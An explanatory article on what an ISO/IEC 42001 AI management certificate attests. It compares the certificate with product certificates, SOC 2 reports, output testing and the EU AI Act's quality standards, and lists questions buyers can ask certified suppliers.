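Some suppliers show customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate means an outside auditor found that the way the company manages its AI systems meets the standard. The auditor doesn't measure how many of the systems' answers are wrong, and the standard sets no limit on that number.

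### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system in an organisation that provides or uses AI products (ISO/IEC, 2023). The term "AI management system" refers to the policies, responsibilities, routines and records that an organisation uses to control its AI, not to a piece of software.

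Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the same order as in ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). Suppose a pension fund runs an assistant that tells members when they can retire. Clause 6 requires the fund to assess the risks, such as a member resigning because of a wrong date, decide what to do about them, and consider the effects on the people concerned. Clause 8 requires it to carry out those plans, and to repeat the risk assessment at set intervals and after significant changes, such as replacing the model. Clause 9 requires it to decide what to measure, how and when, keep the results, audit itself and have senior managers review the findings. If something falls short, clause 10 requires the fund to correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

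The fund chooses its own measure and target. It might count wrong dates in a random sample of answers, or count only complaints. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to laws, contracts and context.

Annex A lists controls that an organisation uses as a starting point. Control A.6.2.6 requires it to document what a running system needs, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates. Control A.6.2.8 requires it to keep event logs at least while the system is in use. The organisation largely decides what goes into the log, and a log of only times and crashes won't help anyone find out why a member got a wrong date. The organisation can also leave out controls if it justifies this in its Statement of Applicability.

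BSI, the British Standards Institution, which certifies companies to the standard, describes the monitoring as continuous evaluation for accuracy, fairness and behavioural drift. The pension fund could do this with a detector on every answer and a labelled sample every week, or with much weaker checks. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers drift when a company retrains a model or changes the technology under it. An auditor therefore has no agreed method to require of the fund.

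### How auditors check it

The first audit has two stages, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 certification for your AI management system*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance software. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents to see whether the management system exists and is ready. In stage 2, the auditor picks some of the controls and asks to see each one at work. Besides a policy, the organisation needs dated records of who applied it, to which AI systems, and with what result.

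To check the pension fund's monitoring, an auditor might pick March and ask for the labelled sample, the error rate staff calculated from it, the minutes of the meeting about that rate, and proof that someone made the changes agreed there. If all of these exist and match the fund's own procedure, the control passes.

Sampling can miss failures. Suppose the fund has records of 400 incidents, and in 20 of them nobody took any corrective action. An auditor who reads ten records at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of the 20.

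A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. Between audits, the organisation is responsible for maintaining the management system. Modulos warns that companies often treat certification as a rush to write documents, which stop matching what staff do as soon as policies change.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, to support competent, consistent and reliable audits (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the market being new. Competence matters for detectors because an auditor who knows only general quality management might accept an AUROC of 0.90 as proof of good monitoring, without asking how many false alarms the detector raises at the threshold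 in use or who labelled the test data.

Even with better auditors, a management-system certificate would not be a finding about a product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies from using a management-system certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product conforms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the rules that a certificate doesn't attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

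### Certificates, reports and signatures

In product certification, the certifier tests or inspects a particular product against requirements for products of that kind, and the result applies to the version examined. Buyers should check what the product is and what the requirements were. Modulos, for example, holds a "product conformity certification" against ISO/IEC 42001 for its own platform. The platform helps companies manage their compliance, so this certificate isn't evidence that any chatbot gives correct answers.

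*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Assessment Catalogue, a method from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that examines individual systems much more closely than an audit of the whole organisation does. Assessors work through a long questionnaire about one application's technical characteristics and operation, and use the evidence to argue that the application meets each requirement. Such an assessment could include a detector's measured recall, which an organisation-wide audit might never cover.

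SOC 2 is a US report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Security is always included, and the company can add other subjects. One of these, processing integrity, covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately. The accountants test the company's controls and don't check whether a chatbot's answers are correct. A Type 2 report lists the tests and any exceptions found, so a buyer can learn more from it than from a one-page certificate.

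Accountants also call this kind of report an attestation, but it is unrelated to cryptographic attestation.

| | What it covers | Who checks | How often | What a pass means | Can it stop a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Typically a full audit every three years and a smaller one each year | The management system meets the standard | No, but it may lead the company to install a check that can |
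| Product certificate | One product or version | A certifier or test laboratory | Usually before sale and after major changes | The version examined met the scheme's requirements | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | A service company's controls | An accounting firm | Usually every year | The controls worked over the period, apart from any listed exceptions | No |
| Cryptographic attestation | The model and software behind an output | The customer's software, using a signature from the hardware | Every output, where a provider offers it | The stated model and software ran | Only if the software rejects answers that lack a passed check |
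| Run-time detection | One output | A program, sometimes with a person | Every output or a sample | The score was below the threshold | Yes, if it flags the error before anyone acts on the answer |

### Anthropic's certificate and its serving faults

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. About seven months later, three faults in its serving software began to make Claude's answers worse, and the company took until September to correct them.

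No auditor had claimed that Anthropic's servers would always send requests to the right place, or that the compiler it used for Google's chips was free of bugs, so a customer who relied on the certificate for either had misunderstood it.

The faults don't prove that the auditor was wrong either. Clause 10 exists because certified organisations are expected to have failures. In Anthropic's public account, engineers found the causes, reversed the changes and wrote new tests, which resembles what the clause requires. Evidence against the certificate would be, for example, that nobody was responsible for monitoring quality, or that staff closed users' complaints without looking into them.

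One of Anthropic's admissions, that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests, does bear on the management system, because clause 9 requires measurement methods that give valid results. An auditor on the next yearly visit could reasonably have asked for proof that the quality tests promised for production systems were running. Companies rarely publish the reports from these visits, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked.

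Claude Code then got worse in March and April 2026 for different reasons, so this decline doesn't show that the earlier corrections had failed. A customer could still fairly ask why users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it, and couldn't infer the answer from the existence of a certificate.

### Whether certification reduces errors

The best argument for certification is that many companies lack the basics. In BSI's own research, cited in its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), only 24% of business leaders had an AI governance programme. A detector is of little use if nobody reads its flags or has the authority to withdraw a bad update. An auditor can check that someone has this job, that the monitoring takes place, and that past alarms led to corrections.

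DNV, another large certifier, sells these audits, as BSI does. Its paper *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* places management systems near the base of a "pyramid of assurance", as the process governance on which a company can build trustworthy AI systems. That seems about right. But the paper also says that one of the standard's aims is to let a company demonstrate the trustworthiness of its AI systems as well as its processes, and an audit of processes can't show that the systems are trustworthy without separate evidence about them.

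*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that an ISO-compliant organisation can still deploy an AI system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable in a particular setting. Modulos, which sells certification software, concedes that a certified organisation "can still ship a weak model".

Suppose the pension fund's procedure is to label 20 answers a month, and staff follow it perfectly. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the fund needs about 390 labels for an 80% chance of noticing, which takes more than nineteen months. During that time, members get twice as many wrong dates, even though every record is in order and each month's result goes to the right manager. An auditor who doesn't know statistics might well be impressed by these records, though one who does could object that a sample of 20 doesn't give valid results.

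According to the AIQI Consortium, a certificate may cover only a single department, and a new company may be able to get one before it is fully operational, provided it can show that suitable procedures and structures are in place. Such a company might not yet have produced many outputs to monitor.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes leaving the auditor's finding unchanged and adding a separate technical diagnosis. The method is for AI that controls physical equipment, and the paper applies it in retrospect to an October 2023 incident involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a US company. ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months after the incident, so the case illustrates the method but isn't an example of a certified company failing.

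It is unknown whether certified organisations have fewer failures. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed research on accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring them. There may also be few certified companies to study so far. BSI says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that more than 100 organisations are working with it to get a certificate.

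A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret. Companies with good engineering may be more likely to apply, which would make certification look effective even if it changed nothing. Certified companies may also record more incidents because they look for them, which would make certification look harmful. A better study would have the same outside reviewers label random samples of each company's outputs before and after certification, and compare the change with the change at similar companies still waiting for their audit.

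### How EU law divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates individual AI systems. Short of a ban, its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but usually not an ordinary shopping assistant. For high-risk systems, the Act treats the quality of the outputs separately from the quality of the organisation.

| Duty on the provider | What it requires | European standard, late October 2026 |
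|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | A level of accuracy suited to the system's purpose, stated in its instructions | In development |
| Logging (Article 12) | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life | In development |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collecting and analysing data on performance while the system is in use | Processes included in EN 18286 |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Documented processes that keep each system in line with the Act | EN 18286, in force |

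The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. A provider has to choose suitable measures and defend them, so a hiring tool and a system that controls a power grid can have very different targets.

Providers must also report serious incidents. Modulos' *Your ISO 42001 Certification Won't Make Your AI System Compliant* (2026) gives the deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The deadlines run from when the provider establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Providers don't have to report wrong answers that do no serious harm, so authorities will see only a small part of a system's errors.

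Most of this is not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the European standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

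Those standards matter because following them can give a company a legal presumption of conformity. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a company this presumption.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". International standards on AI tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also concentrate on the organisation, while the Act needs requirements for each product, from its first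 design to its use by customers. The brief doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's views.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, so the contrast is a little too sharp if it implies that the standard ignores the public. The argument about products is stronger, because a company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 with one monitoring policy for ten systems but would need separate evidence of accuracy for each high-risk system under the Act. The researchers do think that some of the standard's clauses are worth reusing.

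Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote their own quality-management standard instead, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished version in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Since then, a provider that conforms to EN 18286 has been presumed to conform to Article 17(1), which lists what a quality-management system must include.

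The October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has separate clauses on monitoring, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. An annex matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains controls on monitoring and on telling users about incidents, but they are less specific than the draft's clauses and aren't tied to the Act's deadlines. Modulos overstates this gap when it concludes from the draft that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent for several of the clauses, including the one on post-market monitoring.

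EN 18286 is a standard for processes, so a provider can be presumed to manage quality adequately even if its system is less accurate than Article 15 requires. In October 2026 it was the only harmonised standard for the Act, so companies had an officially recognised way to show that they manage quality, but not yet one to show that their outputs are accurate enough.

### Certification with repeated tests

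AIUC-1 certification combines an audit of a company's controls with tests of its AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Outside testers try to make the agent fail at least once every three months, and their tests cover hallucinated answers and unsafe use of tools. A certificate lasts a year, provided the company keeps up the tests.

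This gives a buyer evidence about outputs that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't have to produce. The link with insurance could also help, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests are too easy. But a company that sells both a standard and the insurance linked to it has a reason to certify many customers.

Quarterly tests are too infrequent to catch many run-time faults. Anthropic's routing bug lasted 30 days, so a single test on a random day in each quarter would have had about a one-in-three chance of coinciding with it. For the fault that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers, which lasted about eight days, the chance would have been 9%. Even while the routing bug was active, only 0.8% of requests to the affected model were misrouted at first, so 500 test requests would have included about four misrouted ones on average. Quarterly tests are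 better suited to lasting weaknesses, such as a tendency to invent refund rules, and the company still needs its own monitoring between tests.

### What to ask a certificate holder

A supplier may keep its audit report confidential, but it can answer most of these questions without handing it over.

- **Which departments and AI systems does the certificate cover?** The scope statement should include the product the buyer will use. BSI points out that a company's existing scope for information security doesn't automatically extend to its AI.
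- **Who issued it?** A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, should have accredited the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. Not all certifiers have this yet.
- **Which Annex A controls did you leave out?** If monitoring or event logs are among them, the buyer should read the reasons in the Statement of Applicability.
- **How many outputs did people label last month, and how many were wrong?** The sample should be random and include outputs that the detector passed.
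- **What are your detector's recall and false positive rate on requests like ours?** Results on trivia questions say little about pension rules.
- **When did your monitoring last find a fault before customers complained, and how long did the correction take?** A supplier that can't name a single case may have been lucky, but it's more likely that its monitoring doesn't find much.
- **Which changes will you tell us about, and what do you test again after each one?** The answer should cover prompts, documents and serving software as well as new models.
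- **If we dispute an answer from three months ago, what can you show us?** A useful record has the model version, the prompt, any retrieved documents, and the result of each check.
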